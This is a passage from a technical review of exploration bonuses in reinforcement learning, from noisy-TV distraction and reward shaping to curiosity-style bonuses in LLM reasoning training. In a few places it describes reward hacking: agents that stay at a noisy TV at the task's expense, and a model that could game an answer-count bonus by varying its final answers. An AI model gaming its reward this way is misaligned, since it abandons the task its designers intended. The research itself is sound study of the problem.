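Rewarding an agent for how far its beliefs move can also favour learning less. Suppose one choice reveals four hidden bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first choice and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first choice earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent earns more by learning fewer bits in separate steps.

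Compression progress has a different weakness. Viteri and colleagues consider two buttons: one reveals a hidden bit and the other shows a coin toss. A compressor that has no information about which button is which can't tell a record of the bit from a record of the toss. They prove that for at least one way of wiring the buttons, some policy with the highest possible compression progress presses the wrong one. It is an open question whether this would still happen if the compressor were given the possible worlds.

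Finally, they construct a score that goes up with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \sum_j w_j \, \ell_j$$

Each $\ell_j$ is the error that remains when a forger tries to reproduce experiment j from an ever longer record, and the weights $w_j$ sum to 1. The infinite list of experiments approximates everything the agent could have tried.

The score is hard to use, partly because no algorithm can calculate it for every policy. A policy could run a computer program in the background and inspect the world only if the program stops, so calculating its score would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible in general. The score also ignores how long the evidence takes to arrive. When no policy can learn everything, the choice of policy depends on the designer's weights. For example, the first move might reveal one of two hidden bits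 and make the other permanently unavailable. A policy that reads the first bit with probability s then has an error of (1 − s)/2 on the first bit and s/2 on the second, and the test cannot rank one value of s above another.

Viteri and colleagues tested simplified versions of the score on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. They calculated the best three-step policies and measured how well a forger could use the resulting records to reproduce the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. Policies that minimised the average forging error beat policies that maximised squared changes in belief on 18 sets, tied on two and lost on two. However, the researchers designed the comparison after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

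### Do people watch the noisy TV?

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, designed a noisy-TV task for human participants. Each of 61 states was a picture on a computer screen, with three disks below it that led to other pictures. Six states formed a path to the goal, and two were traps that led back to the start. At the fourth state on the path, one disk led at random to one of 50 further pictures, none of which ever gave a reward. From each of these, one disk led back to the path and the other two led to another random picture.

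The participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to reach a goal five times. Everyone reached the same goal each time, because the chance of reaching the others was tiny. The researchers assigned that goal's value at random, so that some people had already found the best prize while others had reason to keep looking. They recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57.

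Before first finding the goal, people learned to avoid the traps but spent a growing share of their time among the random pictures. That share rose by 7 to 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval) from the first half of the search to the second. After finding the goal, people with the 2-franc goal explored the most, and their searches didn't get shorter over the remaining four rounds. They had a reason to search, since better prizes existed somewhere. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept returning to the random pictures, which is stronger evidence of distraction because they had nothing to gain.

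Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could redraw the entire path from the traps to the last state before the goal, and at least 75% remembered any given link, so they weren't simply lost.

A model that seeks novelty explained these choices better than models that seek surprise or information gain. An agent that seeks information should lose interest once it has learned that the moves are random. Novelty lasts much longer, because it takes about 225 random moves on average to see all 50 pictures. An earlier experiment, *Novelty is not surprise*, also found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise did. Someone looking for a prize has a reason to try places they haven't seen, even if they have nothing to learn there. The paper suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if they had to draw an accurate map. That could help reconcile these results with a 2021 study by Alexandr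 Ten and colleagues, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* cites as evidence that people track their own learning progress.

### Testing a bonus before use

These experiments suggest a fairly cheap set of checks to run before combining a bonus with a real task:

1. Train an agent on the bonus alone and plot what it earns in each part of the environment. The bonus should approach zero wherever there is nothing left to learn.
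2. Add a screen that changes by itself, then one that the agent can switch between a few pictures, then one that shows a new picture at every press. A method that copes with one may fail on another.
3. Measure how many different states the agent reaches, since its task score can rise while it is stuck, as in Bank Heist.
4. Run the same comparison without noise, using several runs of equal length. Protection against noise may make the agent explore less when there isn't any.
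5. Build a tiny environment in which one irreversible first move reveals a hidden fact and another leads to randomness that the agent already understands. Calculate the best policy exactly. If it skips the fact, better training will only make the agent skip it more reliably.

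## Adding the bonus to the task reward and taking it away

A bonus that passes those checks can still harm the task if the designer gives it too much weight. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The direct one gets the parcel there on time, for a task reward of 1, and earns no bonus because the robot knows it well. The other goes past a screen of static, which makes the parcel late and cuts the task reward to 0.4, but earns a bonus of 0.5 every time. With weight β on the bonus, the totals are

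$$\text{direct} = 1, \qquad \text{detour} = 0.4 + 0.5\,\beta$$

The detour has the higher total when β is above 1.2. At β = 2 it is worth 1.4, so an agent that maximises the combined reward perfectly delivers every parcel late. More training won't help, because the agent has already found the best policy for the reward it gets.

If the detour has a count-based bonus of 1/√n instead, the problem is temporary. The detour gives more total reward only while n is below (β/0.6)², which is about 11 trips at β = 2 and 1,111 at β = 20. Making the weight β ten times larger therefore makes a hundred times as many parcels late. But with β close to zero, the robot might never learn that the detour contains a shortcut.

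*Position* (2024) tried bonus weights (β) from 0 to 5 in a simple world of four rooms. At β = 5, the agent practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had faded. The right weight depends on the task rewards the agent will come across, which the designer often doesn't know in advance.

### Putting the two rewards on one scale

The best weight also depends on the units of the bonus. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tuned four bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge for *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. The best weights spanned a 2,000-fold range: 0.1 for pseudo-counts from a neural network, 0.005 for ICM, 0.0005 for pseudo-counts from a simpler density model and 0.00005 for RND.

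Dividing the bonus by its typical size makes it easier to reuse a weight. Burda and colleagues divide by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns. *DEIR* (2023) subtracts the running average μ of the bonus and divides by its standard deviation σ:

$$\text{normalised bonus} = \frac{r_{\text{intrinsic}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If three rooms have bonuses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the normalised values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If all three bonuses later shrink to a tenth of their size, the normalised values return to −1.2, 0 and 1.2 once the running averages adjust. Normalisation therefore stops the bonus from fading as the rooms become familiar, so the designer has to reduce its weight.

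### Separate value estimates

The return is a sum of rewards, so an agent can estimate the future task reward and the future bonus separately and add the results:

$$V = V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{bonus}}$$

RND estimates the value of the bonus and the task reward separately, using two outputs on one network. Each reward can then have its own discount factor and its own rule for what happens when a game ends. Burda and colleagues let the agent count bonuses from later games, but not task rewards. An agent that expected no more bonus after losing would be too cautious to explore, whereas a human player will risk a difficult jump to a secret room because they can start again. If task rewards also carried over, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

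In Montezuma's Revenge, counting bonuses from later games led the agent to find more rooms but hardly changed its average score. Raising the discount factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. A reward 1,000 steps away then counts for 0.37 of its value instead of 0.00004. Also raising the discount factor for the bonus made performance worse. When both rewards stopped at the end of a game, a single value estimate did slightly better than separate estimates for each reward, so separating them had no benefit of its own.

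*When should agents explore?* (2021) also uses separate estimates, so that its agent can switch between pursuing the task and pursuing the bonus.

### Sixty games with one learner

Taïga and colleagues tested whether bonuses help in general. They added each bonus to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained it on 60 Atari games. They also tested NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights, and ε-greedy exploration without a bonus. The table shows some of the scores after 50 million frames.

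| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (simpler model) | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,435 | 1,220 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 904 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 4,433 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 62 | 64 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 | 5,589 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 4,959 | 6,489 | 13,982 |

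After 200 million frames, RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, far more than ε-greedy. But in the other games that researchers consider hard to explore, ε-greedy did about as well as any bonus, and in Gravitar it did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly as much. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy overall.

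The researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned two of them on five other games, but the conclusion stayed the same. Training for a billion frames did not change it either. The longer training helped only RND in Montezuma's Revenge and none of the bonuses in the other hard games.

Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make a bonus redundant because it replays rare but important experiences more often. Results on Venture fit this explanation, since an agent without a bonus scored nothing in the RND experiments but Rainbow did well with ε-greedy alone. The benefit of a bonus therefore depends on the learning algorithm, and results from a weak learner may overstate it.

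A later comparison with a different learner, PPO, reached a similar result. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) estimated a 49% chance that an agent with RND beats one trained only on the task reward across 61 Atari games, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that several earlier comparisons left out rewards for learning skills, so most of this evidence is about novelty and prediction error.

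### Fading the bonus out

The simplest way to keep a bonus from distorting the final policy is to reduce its weight to zero before training ends. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), a method by Behboudian and colleagues, lowers the weight by a fixed amount each episode. If the schedule is 1,000 episodes long, half the weight is left after 500. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use exponential decay:

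$$\beta_t = \beta_0 (1 - \kappa)^t$$

With κ = 0.001, the weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 1,000 steps of the schedule and to 0.005% after 10,000, but it never reaches zero.

After the bonus ends, the agent needs enough training to unlearn whatever it did only for the bonus. But if the bonus ends too early, the agent may not have found the task reward yet.

A fixed schedule cannot adjust to the agent's performance. Yuan and colleagues had the training program choose repeatedly between several bonuses and no bonus. It chose using the upper-confidence-bound rule for multi-armed bandits, with the estimated task return as the reward. In three small grid-world games, where the choice was between one bonus and none, agents trained this way learned faster and scored higher than agents that always or never received the bonus.

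### Using the bonus only while it helps

Chen and colleagues treat the problem as one of constrained optimisation. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest combined return among those that do as well as possible on the task. Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The exploring policy's reward is

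$$r = (1 + \alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

α rises when the exploring policy earns less task reward than the task policy, which reduces the bonus's relative weight, and falls when it earns more. At α = 0, the two rewards have equal weight, and at α = 4, the bonus has a fifth of the weight of the task reward. The policies take turns collecting data, and each learns from the other's experience with a correction for the difference between the two policies.

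The researchers first tried this in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places every episode. The dots kept the RND bonus high, and an agent with RND did worse than one with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about the first half-million steps and rose after the agent found the goal.

Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of beating training on the task reward alone (confidence interval 62% to 67%). It also had a 59% chance of beating an RND agent whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. These percentages measure how often EIPO wins, not by how much. In the games where RND helps, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference.

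A single schedule would fit these games poorly. In most of them α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell near the end, giving the bonus more weight, and the score jumped. EIPO still depends on the quality of the bonus, and its gains were less consistent when ICM supplied it. Yuan and colleagues object that EIPO is complicated to implement.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

Designers can also choose a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bonus without this property. A simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in small circles because it gained reward when it approached the goal and lost none when it moved away.

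Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved this problem in 1999 with potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and γ = 1. A cyclist that rides from 5 metres away to 3 metres away gains 2, and loses 2 on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing. Over an episode of N steps, the potentials in between cancel, leaving

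$$\text{total bonus} = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can affect where it finishes, so in tasks that end, the designer sets the final potential to zero. The bonus then changes every policy's return by an amount that depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change, so the best policy stays the same.

Most curiosity rewards don't have this form, because the potential has to depend only on the state and a curiosity reward also depends on the agent's history. Rewards based on visit counts or prediction errors are also never negative, so an agent that goes round a loop keeps all the reward it collected on the way.

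Forbes and colleagues add exploration bonuses to the task reward as usual and subtract them later, either at the end of the episode or after a fixed delay. This method works if a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. In two simple grid worlds, it stopped agents from settling on bad policies and sometimes sped up learning.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that on Montezuma's Revenge, a harder task, neither these conversions nor PIES could beat an agent that kept its RND bonus. Discounting may partly explain why the conversions did no better. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 23,000 at the end of the episode.

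The 2025 paper proposes another method, ADOPS, which adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best for the task. ADOPS did beat RND in Montezuma's Revenge, but its ideal version uses the true values of the actions, and a real agent can only estimate them.

### Bonuses as estimates of what information is worth

Potential-based shaping can make a bonus harmless without making it useful. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a theory of when a bonus helps. They treat learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes both the agent's situation s and its history h, meaning everything it has observed so far. If V* is the best expected return and h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything, then

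$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The first term applies the earlier definition of the value of information to everything the agent has learned so far. The value of opportunity depends on where the agent is, for example on how close it is to a goal it knows about.

Many learning algorithms choose actions as if they would learn nothing more, so they underestimate the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues interpret exploration bonuses as estimates of the missing value. A bonus based on prediction error gets this estimate wrong at a noisy TV, where the error is high but the information is worthless. They describe an agent that stays at the TV as reward hacking, because it maximises the combined reward at the expense of the task reward.

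Their remedy is a potential φ(h) that depends on the agent's whole history:

$$F = \gamma\, \phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

They prove that such a bonus never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form of bonus can guarantee this. To protect the policy that an ordinary agent learns, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall. For any margin ε, such a potential eventually has less than ε left to gain, and from then on the best policy under the combined reward is within ε of the best policy for the task. The theorem doesn't establish when that happens, and training may end first.

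The number of different levers an agent has tried is one such potential. Lidayan and colleagues say information gain is another, but an agent's certainty can fall, as in the earlier coin example. A designer could instead use the highest certainty the agent has reached so far.

To remove the incentive to watch a noisy TV, they replace prediction-error curiosity with two potentials:

- The potential of a state is the error that a fixed model makes on it. The agent gains by reaching an unfamiliar state, but it loses the gain when it leaves and earns nothing more by staying.
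- The potential of a history is the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has reached on a fixed set of test cases. Watching static can't keep raising this accuracy.

The designer can update the fixed model and the test cases from time to time, but not during an episode.

Lidayan and colleagues tested potentials in four small problems:

| Problem | Result with an ordinary bonus | Result with a potential |
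|---|---|---|
| Eight states, with a noisy TV near the start and a reward at the far end | Prediction error: the agent watched the TV and earned almost no task reward | The two potentials above: the agent found the reward faster than with no bonus |
| An underpowered car in a valley | Distance from the bottom: the car avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus | Greatest distance so far: the car learned to reach the goal sooner |
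| 100 levers, one of which pays 10 | Variety in the last ten pulls: the agent kept switching between the paying lever and others | Number of levers tried: the agent settled on the paying lever |
| Training a learner to play two slot machines with ten pulls | Pulls of the first machine to pay out: the learner stuck with that machine too often | The same count as a potential: the learner improved faster and still reached the best strategy |

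The choice of potential still matters. Using the car's current distance as an ordinary state potential neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back.

The TV result shows that the conversion can work, but is weak evidence that it would work on larger problems. The researchers wrote the fixed model by hand, with no error at the start, a small error nearby and a larger one further away, which gave the agent a hint about which way to go. A model trained on camera images might not give such a useful hint.

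### The best policy and the policy that training finds

Once the weight on a bonus is zero, the agent's reward is the task reward alone, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is best. But it may have affected which policy training found, as an exploration bonus is meant to do. Even a potential-based bonus can have this effect. Forbes and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial parameters, and these can affect where training ends.

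The same effect can preserve a behaviour that was useful only for the bonus. Suppose a robot can take a direct route worth 1 in task reward, or go through every room on the way for 0.99. While the rooms earn a bonus, it learns to take the long route on 99.9% of trips. The designer then removes the bonus. In a simple model, the robot's preference for the direct route is a number x, its probability of taking that route is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and training pushes x upwards at a rate proportional to

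$$p\,(1-p) \times 0.01$$

When the robot takes the direct route with probability p = 0.001, the push toward that route is about 0.00001. For a robot that takes each route half the time, the push is 0.0025, or 250 times stronger. Because the first robot almost never tries the direct route, it learns very slowly that this route is better. If training stops soon after the bonus reaches zero, the robot will still go through every room. If the two routes have exactly the same task reward, further training on that reward does not push the robot toward either route.

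Training a separate policy for the task reduces this risk, because the bonus never directly rewards that policy's actions. The exploring policy can still influence the task policy, however. EIPO's two policies share the part of the network that processes images, and a task policy trained only on an explorer's data can learn only from the places the explorer visited.

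## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

Much of the reinforcement learning now used on language models rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems or code that must pass tests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this training in the standard terms. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward is zero until the answer is finished, when the program typically gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

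GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with each other. Answer i gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, like an agent that has never opened the combination lock.

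### Why the answers become alike

A language model starts with many ways of answering a question, and reinforcement learning narrows them, partly because of its update rule. In a simplified model that Orney, Hamid and colleagues use in *Poly-EPO* (2026), the update to an answer is proportional to its current probability times its advantage. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and both methods always work. The advantages are equal, but the update towards algebra is six times as large, so algebra's lead over geometry grows even though the reward favours neither method.

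*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared models during training with untrained copies that had the same number of attempts at the same questions. The models in training solved more questions at first, but eventually solved fewer than the untrained copies. They also gave fewer different answers to the questions they had not yet solved. This is surprising, because a question with no correct answers gives zero advantage and so does not directly change the model. The loss of variety must have spread from the questions the models had already solved.

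Researchers use "exploration" to describe several methods. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens. This makes the output more random, but a model can choose at random between "so", "thus" and "hence" and still solve every problem the same way. Other bonuses compare whole answers and reward those that differ from the rest, but a model that writes ten different proofs learns only which ones the checker accepts. Neither kind of bonus requires the model to find out anything about an environment, such as which file in a codebase causes a crash.

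Training can also preserve variety without a bonus. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction and added a new marking criterion every 100 steps. The model's output stayed random enough for its writing to keep improving past 1,000 steps, whereas quality levelled off within a few hundred steps under a fixed set of criteria.

### A bonus for improbable answers

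Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried the hashed visit counts that Tang and colleagues had used on Atari. Most of the model's reasoning fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one argument from another. *Count Counts* (2025) also uses counts, but estimates them with a small extra network, and reports better results on reasoning tests.

Dai and colleagues instead reward the model for answers it was unlikely to give. For an answer o of T tokens to question q, the bonus is

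$$B = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Choosing the first adds 0.105 to the sum and choosing the second adds 2.30. An entropy bonus would be 0.325 in both cases, because it depends on the probabilities and not on the choice. The average surprise is also 0.325, so the two bonuses pay the same on average, but the perplexity bonus pays more for the unlikely choice.

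The researchers cap the bonus so that it can't outweigh correctness:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \omega \, \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, ω = α = 1 and κ = 2, a correct answer gets 1.1 if B is 0.1 and 1.5 if B is 2.3. A wrong answer gets −0.9 and −0.5 for the same values of B. Unfamiliar correct answers therefore get the most and confident mistakes the least. Unlike a count, this bonus doesn't track how often the model has given an answer before, so an answer that becomes rare during training earns a large bonus again.

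A second version is for algorithms that estimate the value of a partly written answer. Several estimators share one language model but train on different random samples of its answers, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. This resembles the disagreement between prediction models described earlier, but here the disagreement is about how likely the answer is to be correct rather than what will happen next. Dai and colleagues prove that under a linear model of the task, the disagreement estimates an elliptical bonus. In practice, the disagreement fell steadily during training and was larger on unfamiliar science questions than on the training questions.

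The experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters and four sets of maths problems. The perplexity bonus raised the average score with GRPO from 48.2% to 50.6%. With PPO, an algorithm that trains a value estimator alongside the policy, using 16 estimators raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%, while using two made almost no difference. The perplexity bonus added 2.5 points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, a gain of less than one question on each year's set of 30.

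The gain also depended on how the researchers removed the bonus:

| Weight on the perplexity bonus | Average score | AIME 2024 questions solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Falling in a straight line | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| High at first, then cut abruptly | 50.6% | 48.5% |

Keeping the bonus on throughout training was no better on average than having no bonus, and it reduced the number of AIME questions the model could solve in 16 attempts. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, whereas during ordinary GRPO training the model gradually became equally confident in both.

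### Random network distillation on reasoning

In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) use random network distillation, which measures novelty by how badly one network predicts the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. Measuring novelty after every token worked badly. Five answers of 253 to 701 tokens produce 2,434 partial answers, and short ones dominate because every answer, long or short, includes them. The researchers therefore score the novelty of each complete answer once. Their two networks are tiny, with layers of 16, 8 and 1 units.

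Only wrong answers earn the novelty reward, and the training program adds it after calculating the advantages:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + \text{novelty}$$

It matters whether the program adds novelty before or after it computes advantages from the rewards. Suppose one of four answers is correct and has no novelty, while the three wrong ones each have a novelty of 1.2. If the program added novelty first, the correct answer would score 1 and the others 1.2, so the correct answer would be below average and training would make it less likely. Adding novelty afterwards leaves the correct answer's advantage at 1.73, but it raises each wrong answer's advantage from −0.58 to 0.62, so training reinforces wrong answers too. The method relies on the wrong answers becoming less novel as they recur.

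The bonus raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 38.7% to 47.4% on a puzzle in which the goal is to make a target number from four given ones. On easier school maths problems, it raised accuracy only from 80.8% to 82.5%. On AIME 2024, the model solved 11 of the 30 questions instead of 9.

The evidence that the bonus made the answers more varied is weaker. On AIME 2024, the model solved no more questions with eight attempts at each than with one, with or without the bonus. Gao and colleagues report that answers during training were more diverse, but they measured diversity by the error of the same predictor network that set the reward.

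### Counting final answers

A simpler count-based method ignores the reasoning and counts only the final answers. Song and colleagues found that even with many attempts, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so a table of counts is practical. The bonus is the count-based one described earlier, 1/√N, capped at 1, where N is how often the model has given that answer to that question so far.

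A model could exploit this by writing a new number at the end of the same argument. To prevent that, the researchers exclude the final answer from the update, so training changes only the reasoning that led to it.

This bonus helped models solve more of the training questions but did not reliably improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the bonus rewards models for repeating wrong answers. The bonus is still 0.71 the second time a model gives the same wrong answer and 0.5 the fourth time. The confidence bound for slot machines rewards repeated plays because payouts vary, but a wrong answer to a maths question is always wrong, so one attempt is enough to rule it out.

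Their better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive until an answer's fourth appearance and negative after it. If every answer in a group is correct, the researchers leave the bonus out, because it would penalise the model for repeating a correct answer. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, three times each, and this version beat plain GRPO on nearly every test measure.

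Counting answers over the whole of training helps a model find correct ones, but the finished model may still give the same answer every time. Song and colleagues therefore tested a penalty on answers that repeat within the current batch, which gave a better balance of accuracy and variety at test time. The two methods differ in the same way as lifetime and episodic counts. The batch penalty does not fade as training goes on, so it still shapes the policy in the last update.

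### Rewarding different routes to the same answer

Counting final answers doesn't distinguish between two arguments that reach the same result. One alternative is to compare the numerical representations that a language model computes from texts. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) builds on the elliptical bonuses described earlier and rewards representations unlike past ones. The paper uses this kind of novelty both in training and to diversify the answers of a trained model. It criticizes methods such as random network distillation for needing extra networks, which complicate the training of large models. *ExTra* (2026) uses the angle between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and also needs no extra training. Both approaches depend on different arguments having clearly different vectors, and the failed hashing experiment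 by Dai and colleagues suggests that they may not.

Orney and colleagues use a second language model to sort answers by their strategy. Their method, Poly-EPO, then scores sets of n answers instead of single ones:

$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} \times \frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{n}$$

A set of four correct answers that all use one strategy scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, while a set with two correct answers and three strategies scores 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all sets, so a wrong answer that uses a new strategy can gain from the correct answers in the same sets. A drawback of the formula is that a set with one correct answer and four strategies scores the same 0.25 as a set with four correct answers and one strategy.

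With an ordinary added diversity bonus of weight λ, a wrong answer has a positive advantage only if its diversity exceeds the average by more than p/λ, where p is the model's accuracy. Diversity is at most 1, so at λ = 0.5 no wrong answer can have a positive advantage once the model is right more than half the time.

Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 53,000 maths problems with Poly-EPO, with plain GRPO, and with GRPO plus a diversity bonus. On held-out tests, the untrained model overtook both GRPO versions with as few as 32 attempts per question. Poly-EPO kept improving with more attempts and solved up to 20% more. During training, the number of strategies among correct answers rose with Poly-EPO, fell with plain GRPO and stayed flat with the added bonus. The language model that counted these strategies also set the reward, which favours Poly-EPO. The answer texts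 provide more independent evidence, because Poly-EPO's answers to a question diverged much earlier than GRPO's, which suggests different approaches and not just different wording at the end.

### A search agent paid for unseen documents

All these methods reward variety in what a model writes. The maths problems offered no outside information to collect, so if any tendency outlasted such a bonus, it would most likely be a tendency to answer in varied ways. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus closer to information-gathering on an agent that can search.

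Their hardest questions take two linked searches. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed the film. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The researchers measure ability by the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of searching. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is

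$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts, its pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 3% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 32. Pass@k at large k therefore shows whether an agent can do a task at all, even if it rarely succeeds.

All the trained agents started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same 200 training questions. An attempt received a bonus of 0.1 if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the current batch had retrieved, compared with a task reward of 1. The table shows how many of 100 linked-search questions each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching.

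| Agent | Solved | Gained over the untrained model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate expert searches | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| Task reward alone, 1,000 steps | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Task reward and bonus, 700 steps | 78 | 4 | 3 |

The agent trained with the bonus gained less than the agent trained on the task reward alone, but a memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the bonus agent's training in the eighth of ten passes through the questions. The agent without the bonus was also at 78 after 850 steps, so the shorter training may explain the entire shortfall. Zhai and colleagues call the result only indicative. Even the main gain is small. If each of the six questions that changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time.

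They suggest the bonus had little to add because the untrained model already produced about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, and training on the task reward alone raised this to about 45. Imitating experts reduced it to 15.

The weight of 0.1 may also have a larger effect than its size suggests. If all eight attempts at a question fail and two of them retrieve unseen sets of paragraphs, those two get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the two attempts get an advantage of 1.73, the same as if only they had been correct. On the hardest questions, the agent would be training on the bonus alone, and the bonus is the same size for irrelevant paragraphs as for useful ones.

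### Sampling without being curious

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of this variety amounts to curiosity. Its standard comes from the tradition of Schmidhuber, a co-author, in which a curious agent has a model of its surroundings and acts to improve it. A language model in use has fixed weights. Sampling more answers, searching through lines of reasoning or retrieving documents changes the model's inputs or which outputs it produces, but not the function that maps inputs to outputs. The paper therefore holds that current agents explore "stochastically", and sets five conditions for calling an agent curious. The first four define curiosity within a given domain, and the fifth extends it to open-ended research.

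| Condition | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and compare it with the result |
| Its predictions improve because of what it observes in the current episode | Its errors on new cases fall by more than those of a copy without the observations |
| It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them | Among actions equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative, and stops doing so when the experimenter removes its learning signal |
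| It keeps the improvement beyond its context window, the limited text it can process at once | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not wiping its stored memory as well |
| It chooses for itself what to investigate | None given |

The perplexity bonus of Dai and colleagues fails the first condition because it measures only how probable the model's own text was and involves no prediction about anything else. Agents that store notes on past failures also fall short if they neither score predictions nor choose actions for the information those actions would reveal. Reinforcement learning normally changes a model's weights between episodes, which is too late to guide the next action in the current episode.

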